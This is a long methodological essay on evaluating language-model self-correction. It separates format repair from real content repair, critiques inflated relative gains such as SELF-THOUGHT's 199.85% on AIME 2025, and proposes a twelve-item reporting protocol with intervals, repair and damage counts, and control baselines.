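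On Humanity's Last Exam, every model except Gemini Pro had a repair rate close to its baseline accuracy, roughly as expected from a plain second attempt. Gemini Pro's repair rate was much lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 22 answers and damaged 17, a difference well within chance. Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly.

Stav and colleagues made 35 comparisons between first and revised answers across seven tests, counting the open-ended and multiple-choice parts of BBEH separately. Nineteen were significant improvements. Ten of those came from the SAT puzzles and the open-ended part of BBEH, where every model gained. Nine of the 25 comparisons on the other five tests were also significant improvements, but four scores fell. Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse on the multiple-choice part of BBEH. Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost points in Codenames,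 where it changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and so rarely kept a good one.

To test whether checkable tasks benefit most from revision, Stav and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 BBEH task types for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Gains had almost no correlation with baseline accuracy (0.05), so low starting scores are unlikely to explain the pattern. Revision added 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 7.9 on Word Sorting, but lowered scores by 3.4 points on spotting sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films, where the models have nothing definite to check.

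## Controlled trials: gains that come from the form of the answer

A model can appear to correct itself when it only rewrites an already correct answer in a form the scoring program can read. This format repair looks the same as self-correction in a table of scores.

### How a program scores an answer

A scoring program extracts the final answer from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. To make extraction easier, the prompt usually tells the model where to put the answer, for example in a LaTeX box or between two tags. If the program finds nothing there, it may try looser rules. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) applies four rules in turn, looking for a standard marker, a box, the words "the answer is", and finally the last number in the reply. Fewer than 0.1% of answers remain unreadable after this.

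Loose scoring rules can also count wrong answers as correct, because a number from the middle of a calculation may happen to match the key. For this reason, *Entropy Regularization* (2026) never falls back on the last number in a response when it scores MATH.

Wan and colleagues use three rules for the comparison. In chess, the move must match the key exactly. In Word Sorting, the program looks for the correct list in the output and ignores small differences in punctuation and spacing. In Game of 24 and on the AIME, it accepts any answer that meets the task's constraints, such as an expression that uses each number once and equals 24.

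Strict scoring rules can reject right answers. A program that compares text character by character marks 0.5 wrong if the answer key has 1/2, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. Better programs compare the two as numbers, or subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero.

*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records unreadable answers separately from wrong ones but, as is usual, counts both as errors. This can lower a score considerably. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* (2024), ChuckMcSneed asked why that model's MATH score was so low on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model had not used the expected closing phrase, and that the program gave no credit without it, even for correct mathematics. Hugging Face later re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with a better answer checker, as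 described in its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

Scoring errors distort a self-correction gain when they affect first and revised answers unequally. This happens easily, because the two prompts differ and a revision gives the model more tokens in which to finish. In MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues had the model restate its answer in the expected form when the program found a formatting error. If researchers do this before any revision, few formatting errors will remain for the revision to fix.

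### Splitting a gain into content and format

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a way to separate the two kinds of gain. They sort the items by whether the program could read both answers, only one of them, or neither. The table shows an invented test of 30 items:

| Answers the program could read | Items | Right at first | Right after revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
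| Both | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the revised answer | 8 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Only the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 5 | 10 | +5 |

The score doubles, a relative gain of 100%. Suppose the model repaired one of the 20 items with two readable answers and damaged another. A paper that didn't check readability would report seven items repaired and two damaged. In the split, content contributes zero, newly readable answers contribute +6, and answers that became unreadable contribute −1. The three parts always add up to the total change because every item belongs to exactly one row.

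Format repair can add at most one right answer for each unreadable first answer, which makes nine in this example. The six new right answers may not all be format repairs, because the model may have solved some of those problems for the first time in the revision. The table doesn't distinguish the two cases, since nobody knows whether the unreadable answers were correct.

### What Chen and colleagues found

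They tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma-4-12B, which has 12 billion. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, programming, multiple-choice questions and factual questions. This gave 29 combinations of model, test and prompt wording, most with 200 to 400 items. Each model answered at temperature 0 and then reviewed its answer up to twice, with no hint about whether it was right.

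The early results were badly distorted. The prompts showed the answer format as "#### <answer>", and the models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. Revisions also ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. With these prompts, revision lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 21.3 points, but with better prompts and a higher token limit it lowered the score by only 1.7. In three of the eight combinations run both ways, an apparent loss became an apparent gain.

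On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the smallest model's total fell from +0.7 to −4.0 points while the format part rose from −3.7 to +0.7. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that the format part followed the total much more closely than the content part did in all eight cases.

The 29 main combinations all use the better prompts, but many of the gains still came from format. Converted into numbers of right answers, some of the results are:

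| Model and test | Items | Total change | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | 400 | +58 | +3 | +55 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | 400 | +42 | 0 | +42 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | 300 | +24 | −7 | +31 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MATH | 200 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | 400 | +13 | +12 | +1 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA consists of short factual questions. In 12 of the 29 combinations, at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, and in those 12 the format part was larger than the content part by a median of 5.5 points (p = 0.002).

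On mathematics and multiple-choice tests, the models with 4 billion parameters or more hardly ever changed a readable answer. The two smallest models changed up to 20% of theirs, usually for the worse. The 2-billion model appeared to gain 24 answers on MMLU, but it had a net loss of 7 among the questions where the program could read both answers. TriviaQA is the main exception, since nearly all of its gain came from content.

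A strict scorer does not create a false gain if it is equally strict with first and revised answers. When Chen and colleagues rescored MATH with a computer algebra program, 92 of the 4-billion-parameter model's 326 readable results changed from wrong to right. The part of the gain that came from content stayed the same, because the old scorer had rejected first and revised answers alike.

### Extracting the answers again under a fixed grammar

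To find out whether the newly readable answers were only format repairs, Chen and colleagues kept the text of every first and revised reply and extracted the answers again. For multiple-choice questions, they added "Final answer (a single letter):" to the end of the reply and let the model produce only one token, which had to be a permitted letter. For GSM8K, they let the model write only digits and number punctuation. These restrictions made every answer readable. They did this for 14 combinations and left out MATH, whose answers are too varied for such a simple grammar.

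If the gains came only from format, forcing the answers should shrink them to the part that came from content. On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter model had gained 14.5 points, of which 0.8 came from content. With forced answers, its gain fell to 5.3 points, 67% of the way from 14.5 to 0.8. The 0.8-billion-parameter model's gain of 2.0 points on the same test became a loss of 1.7.

Chen and colleagues report that the method closed a median of 71% of the gap in eight combinations where at least 8% of the first answers were unreadable. Their table shows only six such combinations, with figures from 55% to 85% and a median that is also 71%. In the two cases they cite where the gap closed completely, both on ARC, fewer than 8% of the first answers were unreadable.

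With every answer readable, revision still added 4.8 points for the 4-billion model on MMLU and 5.3 for the 9-billion model, although the content part was close to zero for both. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content part may miss real repairs among the unreadable first answers, or that forcing an answer gives the model another small chance to think. A third possibility is that some first replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the forced letter was a guess, while the revision had room to finish. That would be a real gain in accuracy, but it would come from the extra tokens rather than from finding a mistake.

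An earlier experiment gives similar evidence. Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to replies that had no readable answer and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this recovered the right answer in 63.5% of cases, while two full rounds of revision recovered only 19%. The same model did clearly better with full revision on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Chen and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory, partly because they corrected the extraction program after seeing where it failed.

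They also ran two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Revision raised their scores by 8 to 27.5 points in five tests, and the content part of the gain was zero in all five. But 22% to 49% of the first answers were unreadable, probably because the models used up their tokens on reasoning. These results show how much a poor scoring set-up can inflate a gain, but they are weak evidence of how well large models correct themselves when they have enough tokens left to answer.

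Format repair can also be a minor factor. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models on university-level questions in materials science. Self-correction turned 233 wrong answers into right ones and 342 right answers into wrong ones. Only 3.5% of the successful corrections fixed an extraction error, and most of the rest fixed formulas, calculations or concepts. Extraction errors caused 3.3% of the changes from right to wrong.

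### Signs of format repair in SELF-THOUGHT

Wan and colleagues do not report the number of unreadable first answers, so readers cannot split the gains from SELF-THOUGHT in this way. Several details suggest that format affected the scores on Game of 24.

One difference is in the wording of the prompts. Both the first prompt and the revision prompt tell the model to put its final answer between tags, but only the revision prompt asks for an answer that is "clear and extractable". The model also sees its own summary of the task, which can include a line on the form of the answer. The first prompt gives an example expression without stating that the tags must contain one.

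In the paper's example with 4, 8, 11 and 13, GPT-4o-mini first wrote (13 − 11) × 8 + 4 = 24, although this expression equals 20, and put only "24" between the tags. A scorer that checks expressions would reject this. After the first round of SELF-THOUGHT, the model put the same expression between the tags, which corrected the form but not the answer. In the second round it found a correct expression, (13 − 11) × (8 + 4). If the original expression had equalled 24, the first round would have counted as a repair even though the mathematics had not changed.

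GPT-4o's low starting score may be another sign that answer format mattered. It solved 17 puzzles at first, against 38 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, although it was well ahead on Word Sorting and chess. Perhaps it gave a bare "24" more often. But GPT-4o also solved only 10 of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt in Suzgun and colleagues' experiments, so it may just be bad at this game. SELF-THOUGHT raised its score to only 37, so better formatting alone could not have fixed most of its failures.

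The strongest sign that the form of the answer affects scores comes from SELF-TICK, a rival method that uses a checklist. With SELF-TICK, o3-mini went from 85 correct puzzles to none, and its score was still zero after another round. It lost only two items on Word Sorting and one on AIME 2024. Probably the model could still solve the puzzles but its revised replies no longer had an expression where the scorer looked for one. If so, SELF-THOUGHT's lead over SELF-TICK on this test is partly a difference in formatting.

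There is less reason to suspect format repair on the other headline tests. The Word Sorting scorer already ignores punctuation and spacing. In the two AIME examples that Wan and colleagues print, the first answers were readable but wrong. One of them was −9, although AIME answers are never negative.

None of this measures how much of the Game of 24 gain came from format. Format repair could account for anywhere from none to all of GPT-4o-mini's 50 repaired puzzles.

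### Rescoring the stored answers

Wan and colleagues could settle most of this by rescoring the stored first answers and the revised answers with a second extractor. For Game of 24, it would find the last expression in each reply that uses the four numbers once each, whether or not it is between the tags, and calculate its value. For 4, 8, 11 and 13, it would find (13 − 11) × 8 + 4, get 20, and still mark the answer wrong. Someone should also read the replies on which the two extractors disagree.

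If format repair raised the first score from 38 to 70 and the revised score from 86 to 88, the relative gain would fall from 126% to 26%. If both scores stayed about the same, format would explain very little of the gain, except where a reply stopped before giving an answer. Those cases would need forced answers like those Chen and colleagues used.

Researchers can rescore saved replies without calling the model again. Hugging Face's staff did this for their leaderboard after finding an error in how it read MATH answers. According to *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, they kept the models' original replies and repeated only the extraction and averaging.

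## Reporting practice: what papers state and what a comparison needs

Hugging Face could rescore its leaderboard because it had kept every model reply. Someone reading a paper usually has only the final scores, and often cannot tell how much they could vary.

### What papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o-mini narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and answered a set of questions about each one.

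The 16% is approximate. Two experts each read the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The review also leaves out papers that test a new method on existing benchmarks, as most self-correction papers do. Among such papers, Stav and colleagues ran a significance test on every comparison, while Wan and colleagues published no tests or intervals.

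A 2024 survey of self-correction papers by Kamoi and colleagues found that many experiments used impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons, which made self-correction look better than it was. Error bars would not reveal these problems. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Reflexion used the correct answers during correction, which a user would not have. Self-Refine used weak prompts for the first answers, which left more room for improvement. A gain over a weak first prompt can be large, statistically significant and repeatable without being evidence about self-correction.

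Wan and colleagues avoided the first problem, because the model in their version of Reflexion judges its own answers without a key. Their AIME prompts raise some doubt about the second. The first prompt tells the model only to answer the question and where to put the answer. The revision prompt calls the model an expert in problem analysis and asks for a "specific, detailed solution". This difference in wording may have had little effect, because GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step in the first answers that the paper prints. But the prompts differ in more than the abstraction, and any of the differences could have contributed to the gain.

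### Standard errors or confidence intervals

Researchers who show uncertainty disagree about how to present it. Miller recommends printing the standard error next to each score, and a reader can roughly double it to get the margin of a 95% interval. Many AI companies plot the standard error as an error bar. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo (2026) objects to the plotted bars but not to the printed numbers. A bar of one standard error on each side has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does.

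Arawjo, who also develops the evalstats toolkit, found that labels explaining the error bars are often missing as well. Scale AI's leaderboard shows an unexplained "range", and Anthropic described how it resampled its results but not whether the bars showed standard errors or intervals. The only report he found with 95% intervals as error bars came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

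The choice of error bar matters a great deal on 30 items. GPT-4o-mini scores 6.7% ± 4.6 and 20% ± 7.3 on AIME 2025, where ± is one standard error. These bars run from 2.1% to 11.2% and from 12.7% to 27.3%, so they do not overlap and the gain looks clear, but the 95% Wilson intervals for the same scores overlap widely.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a significant difference because two 95% intervals touch. Arawjo notes that when they just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A before-and-after comparison should therefore include an interval for the difference itself.

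Arawjo proposes "smudge plots" to make uncertainty easier to see. They show the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out towards the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals, so that readers do not treat the edge of the bar as a sharp limit. A self-correction paper could plot each gain in percentage points this way, with a line at zero.

### What the guides recommend

NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing AI 800-2, a voluntary guide for people who run automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it released the first public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's guide. It is a joint guide from ten governments, including those of the United States,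 the United Kingdom and Japan. In July 2026 it still linked to NIST's first draft, so NIST's advice may change.

The international guide recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a given difference. Bean and colleagues also want authors to justify their sample size and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. NIST's draft advises authors to consider publishing results for each item as well as totals.

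Recommendations on repeated runs differ. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who reran small models on the AIME, set a minimum of ten seeds for tests of that size. NIST's draft lets evaluators weigh the number of attempts per item against cost, and the international guide takes a similar view. Princeton University researchers argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that repeated runs should instead be a basic requirement. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times because an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails different tasks each time.

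Five runs are enough to show that a model is inconsistent. Ten is a sensible minimum for an average score on 30 items, although more runs cannot make up for having so few items.

The guides also differ on how to calculate uncertainty. NIST's statistics report, AI 800-3, favours models that estimate a difficulty for every question. Two right answers out of 30 provide too little information to fit such a model well. An interval calculated from repairs and damage needs fewer assumptions, and a reader can check it by hand.

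The international guide recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for both sides of a comparison, but it allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to bring out a model's best performance. In self-correction research, the baseline should therefore also get a good prompt. If researchers spend weeks improving the revision prompt and minutes on the baseline prompt, the measured gain partly reflects that difference in effort.

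These guides are mainly for people who evaluate models. Researchers who test a self-correction method also need controls to show that the method caused the gain.

### SCoRe: clearer reporting, with one trap

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind report their gains in a way that avoids most of the problems with percentages. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself. The first stage of training rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The model is not given the correct answers during testing.

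The paper reports an "absolute 15.6% gain" on MATH and an absolute 9.1% gain on the programming problems of HumanEval, where "absolute" means percentage points. For each training method, it also reports the accuracy of the first and second answers, the difference between them, and the shares of all problems where the model changed its answer from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Every score in the table below is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a test of 500 problems, so we can convert the results into counts. The model is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The last two rows show a simpler kind of training that Kumar and colleagues tried before SCoRe.

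| Training | First answers right | Repaired | Damaged | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
| The same, plus pairs with two right answers | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 |

Nearly all of the improvement from training on pairs came from the model damaging fewer right answers, 18 instead of 79. It repaired only four more wrong answers than before. In the last row, the model neither repaired nor damaged any answers. A reader could not tell these three different kinds of behaviour apart from the scores alone, and without the repair and damage figures would probably think that training on pairs had taught the model to fix mistakes.

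The 15.6-point gain reported for SCoRe is the difference between two changes in accuracy from a model's first answers to its second. Revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points after SCoRe training and lowered it by 11.2 points without that training. The difference is a fair measure of how much the training improved the model's ability to revise, but a reader could easily take it as the amount that revision adds to the score. The abstract makes this misreading more likely because it gives the figure without the word "absolute". A relative gain would have been meaningless here, since the starting value is negative.

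Kumar and colleagues also compared self-correction with voting over the same number of samples, from 2 to 32. They found that using some of the samples for correction worked better than using them all for independent answers. Few self-correction papers include such a comparison.

### A protocol for self-correction papers

The 12 items below would fit in one results table and an appendix. Bean and colleagues suggest that authors who skip part of their checklist explain why, and the same rule would work well for this list.

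1. The number of items tested. With this number, a reader can turn every percentage back into a count. It should be the number the authors used, not the size of the collection it came from, as Wan and colleagues' 3,500 chess positions seem to be.

2. Both raw scores, as counts. With these, a reader can work out any measure of gain and compare the baseline with other teams' results for the same model.

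3. The difference in percentage points, with a 95% interval. The interval should come from an item-by-item comparison of the first and revised answers. It shows the range of gains that fit the data, whether or not the result is significant.

4. The relative gain, but only next to the raw scores. On its own, a large percentage may reflect nothing more than a low baseline.

5. Repairs and damage, as counts and as rates. The rates show how the model treats its right and wrong answers, and a reader can use them to estimate the effect at a different starting accuracy. The counts are also what the interval depends on.

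6. The number of runs, the temperature and the token limit. Authors should state whether a score is an average and how much it varied between runs. Without the token limit, readers can't tell whether a low baseline came from unfinished answers.

7. A sampling baseline that uses the same number of tokens. For integer answers, this can be a majority vote. For puzzles that a program can check, the fair rival is to keep sampling until an answer passes. The token count has to include critiques and summaries.

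8. A plain "try again" control. The model gets the revision prompt without the critique, or without whatever the new method adds, and answers every item again, including those it got right. If the score rises as much as it does with the full method, the critique contributed nothing.

9. A second extractor for both sets of answers. Authors should report how many answers each program could not read, and read the replies on which the two programs disagree. The international guide recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The answer key also needs checking. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, that made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

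10. A fresh test. The problems should be newer than the model's training data, and the authors should not have used them while writing their prompts. A record of each prompt change, which the international guide also recommends, lets readers check this. The type of problem matters too. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME's authors choose numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a good score does not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

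11. Results for every combination of model and test. If authors show only the best results, readers can't tell how many others there were. A full table also lets readers pool the results of several models.

12. The full replies, labelled by item and run. With these, anyone can recalculate the scores, intervals, repairs and damage, and can try a different extractor.

### SELF-THOUGHT on AIME 2025

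Here is the protocol applied to the 199.85% gain. The last column gives the extra model calls Wan and colleagues would need for ten runs of one round, at three calls per problem, assuming they have already made one run.

| Item | What Wan and colleagues published | Status | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 30 | Complete | 0 |
| Raw scores | 6.67% and 20.0%, or 2 and 6 right | Complete | 0 |
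| Difference and interval | 13.33 points, no interval | Partial | 0 |
| Relative gain next to scores | 199.85% in the introduction, scores only in a later table | Partial | 0 |
| Repairs and damage | 4 repaired, none damaged | Complete | 0 |
| Runs and settings | No number of runs, temperature or token limit | Missing | 810 |
| Equal-cost sampling | Votes over 3 and 5 answers, in a chart without numbers | Partial | 600 |
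| "Try again" control | None | Missing | 300 |
| Second extractor | None, and no count of unreadable answers | Missing | 0 |
| Fresh test | Exam newer than the model, no history of the prompts | Partial | 0 |
| Every model and test | All 30 combinations | Complete | 0 |
| Full replies | A few printed examples | Missing | 0 |

We can calculate the missing interval from the published counts. One standard method adds half an item to the count for each of the four possible outcomes before applying the usual formula, which makes it more reliable on small tests. It gives an interval of −0.5 to +25.5 points for the gain. Other methods put the lower end slightly above zero, so the result is borderline.

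A vote over three answers is a fairer baseline than it first appears, because it uses as many calls as the headline result. That result comes from one round of SELF-THOUGHT, which takes three calls per problem, counting the first answer. Reporting how many problems the vote got right would have given readers most of the comparison they need.

The closest method to a "try again" control is Reflex, in which the model reflects on its first answer and revises it. Reflex raised GPT-4o-mini's right answers from 2 to 3, SELF-TICK raised them to 4, and Reflexion left them at 2. None of these methods used SELF-THOUGHT's revision prompt without the abstraction, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the prompt.

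Their most useful decision was to publish every combination of model and test. These are the results for all six models on AIME 2025:

| Model | Right at first | Repaired | Damaged | Right after one round | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 200% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 67% |
| o3-mini | 22 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 22 | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
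| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 400% |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 5 | 65 | 30% |

Across the models, 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. This is much stronger evidence than the four corrected answers from GPT-4o-mini alone. The pooled gain is 30% in relative terms, or 8.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the headline figure but more credible. It still covers only 30 problems, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the abstraction from that of the changed prompt.

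The headline sentence could read: "One round of SELF-THOUGHT, which uses three model calls per problem instead of one, raised GPT-4o-mini's correct answers from 38 to 86 of 98 on Game of 24 (+49 points, 95% interval 37 to 59), from 44 to 80 of 80 on Word Sorting (+45 points, 33 to 55) and from 2 to 6 of 30 on AIME 2025 (+13 points, −0.5 to 25.5)." If the figures come from a single run, the sentence should include that. For the AIME, "from 50 to 65 of 180 across six models" would be a better summary than any single model's result.

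This version is about twice as long as the original, but a reader can see immediately that the evidence is strong for the first two gains and weak for the third. In the original, the AIME figure is the largest of the three and looks the most impressive.

### Cost

Ten runs and two extra baselines cost very little with GPT-4o-mini, though authors may object to the expense. Completing the table above takes 1,710 extra calls, and repeating the whole experiment on AIME 2026 takes another 1,800. At OpenAI's launch price of 60 cents per million output tokens, all 3,510 replies would cost a little over two dollars if each had about 1,000 tokens. The prompts would cost less than that.

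Large reasoning models write much longer answers and cost more per token, so the same experiments could cost perhaps fifty times as much, and running six models on five tests multiplies the cost again. Wan and colleagues say they left out GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 partly because running everything again would have cost considerably more. The international guide treats cost as a legitimate constraint but leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

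Researchers can often make room for repeated runs by dropping something less useful. Wan and colleagues used 330 calls to run GPT-4o-mini through five rounds of correction on AIME 2025. Rounds two to five took 240 of those calls and raised the score from 6 to 7. With the same 240 calls, they could have repeated the first round more than twice, which would have shown whether its jump from 2 to 6 was typical.

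The best use of a limited number of runs depends on the claim. Running six models once each can show that a method tends to help, as the pooled result does, but a claim about how much it helps one model needs repeated runs of that model.

### Too few hard problems

Another objection is that researchers cannot produce 470 new olympiad problems just to detect a gain of 5 points.

Papers that test weaker models, however, mostly have small samples by choice. AIME 2025 was too hard for GPT-4o-mini, and the international guide warns that benchmarks that are too hard or too easy are not useful for comparing models. MATH-500 has more than 16 times as many problems, and weaker models already solve a good share of them, so a paper can measure both how many problems a method newly solves and how many it newly gets wrong. MATH-500 is older, so contamination is a bigger risk. A paper could use it to measure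 the size of the gain and the latest AIME to check that the gain carries over to new problems.

The strongest models have too few hard problems to be tested on, because even MATH-500 is too easy for them. Their developers can still learn from a few problems by running each one many times. Suppose a model fails a problem in all ten first attempts and solves it in eight of ten revisions. If revision made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. The result shows that revision helps on that problem, but developers need to test more problems to claim that it helps on similar ones.

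### Early results

Requiring statistical significance on 30 items would rule out nearly all methods with a small true gain. This partly supports researchers who argue that a new idea only needs a promising signal, and that strict standards would lead people to abandon good methods early.

The protocol doesn't require a significant result. A paper can report "four repairs, no damage, one run", which is a good signal and a good reason to run a larger test. This also takes less space than "a 199.85% improvement on AIME 2025" with an explanation of the baseline. Giving a pilot result as a precise percentage in an introduction is a problem because later papers may quote the percentage without mentioning that it comes from 30 problems.

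A result also cannot count as early indefinitely. Wan and colleagues tested many models, rival methods and ablations, so a "try again" control would have been a small addition.

### The cheapest improvements

Nine of the 12 items need no further model calls. Anyone who has run the experiment already has the number of items, the raw scores, the repairs and damage, and the results for every model. Computing the interval takes a few minutes, and the relative gain only has to be moved next to the raw scores. Adding a second extractor is perhaps a day's work, most of it spent reading the replies from which the two programs extract different answers. Releasing the replies takes some tidying, but it brings the most benefit for the effort because other people can then do the rescoring and the statistics.

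Of the three items that need new calls, the "try again" control needs the fewest, one per problem. On AIME 2025 it would need several runs to show anything, because the numbers are so small. Game of 24 would be a better place to start, because 98 calls with the revision prompt but no abstraction would show whether most of GPT-4o-mini's large gain there came from the prompt.
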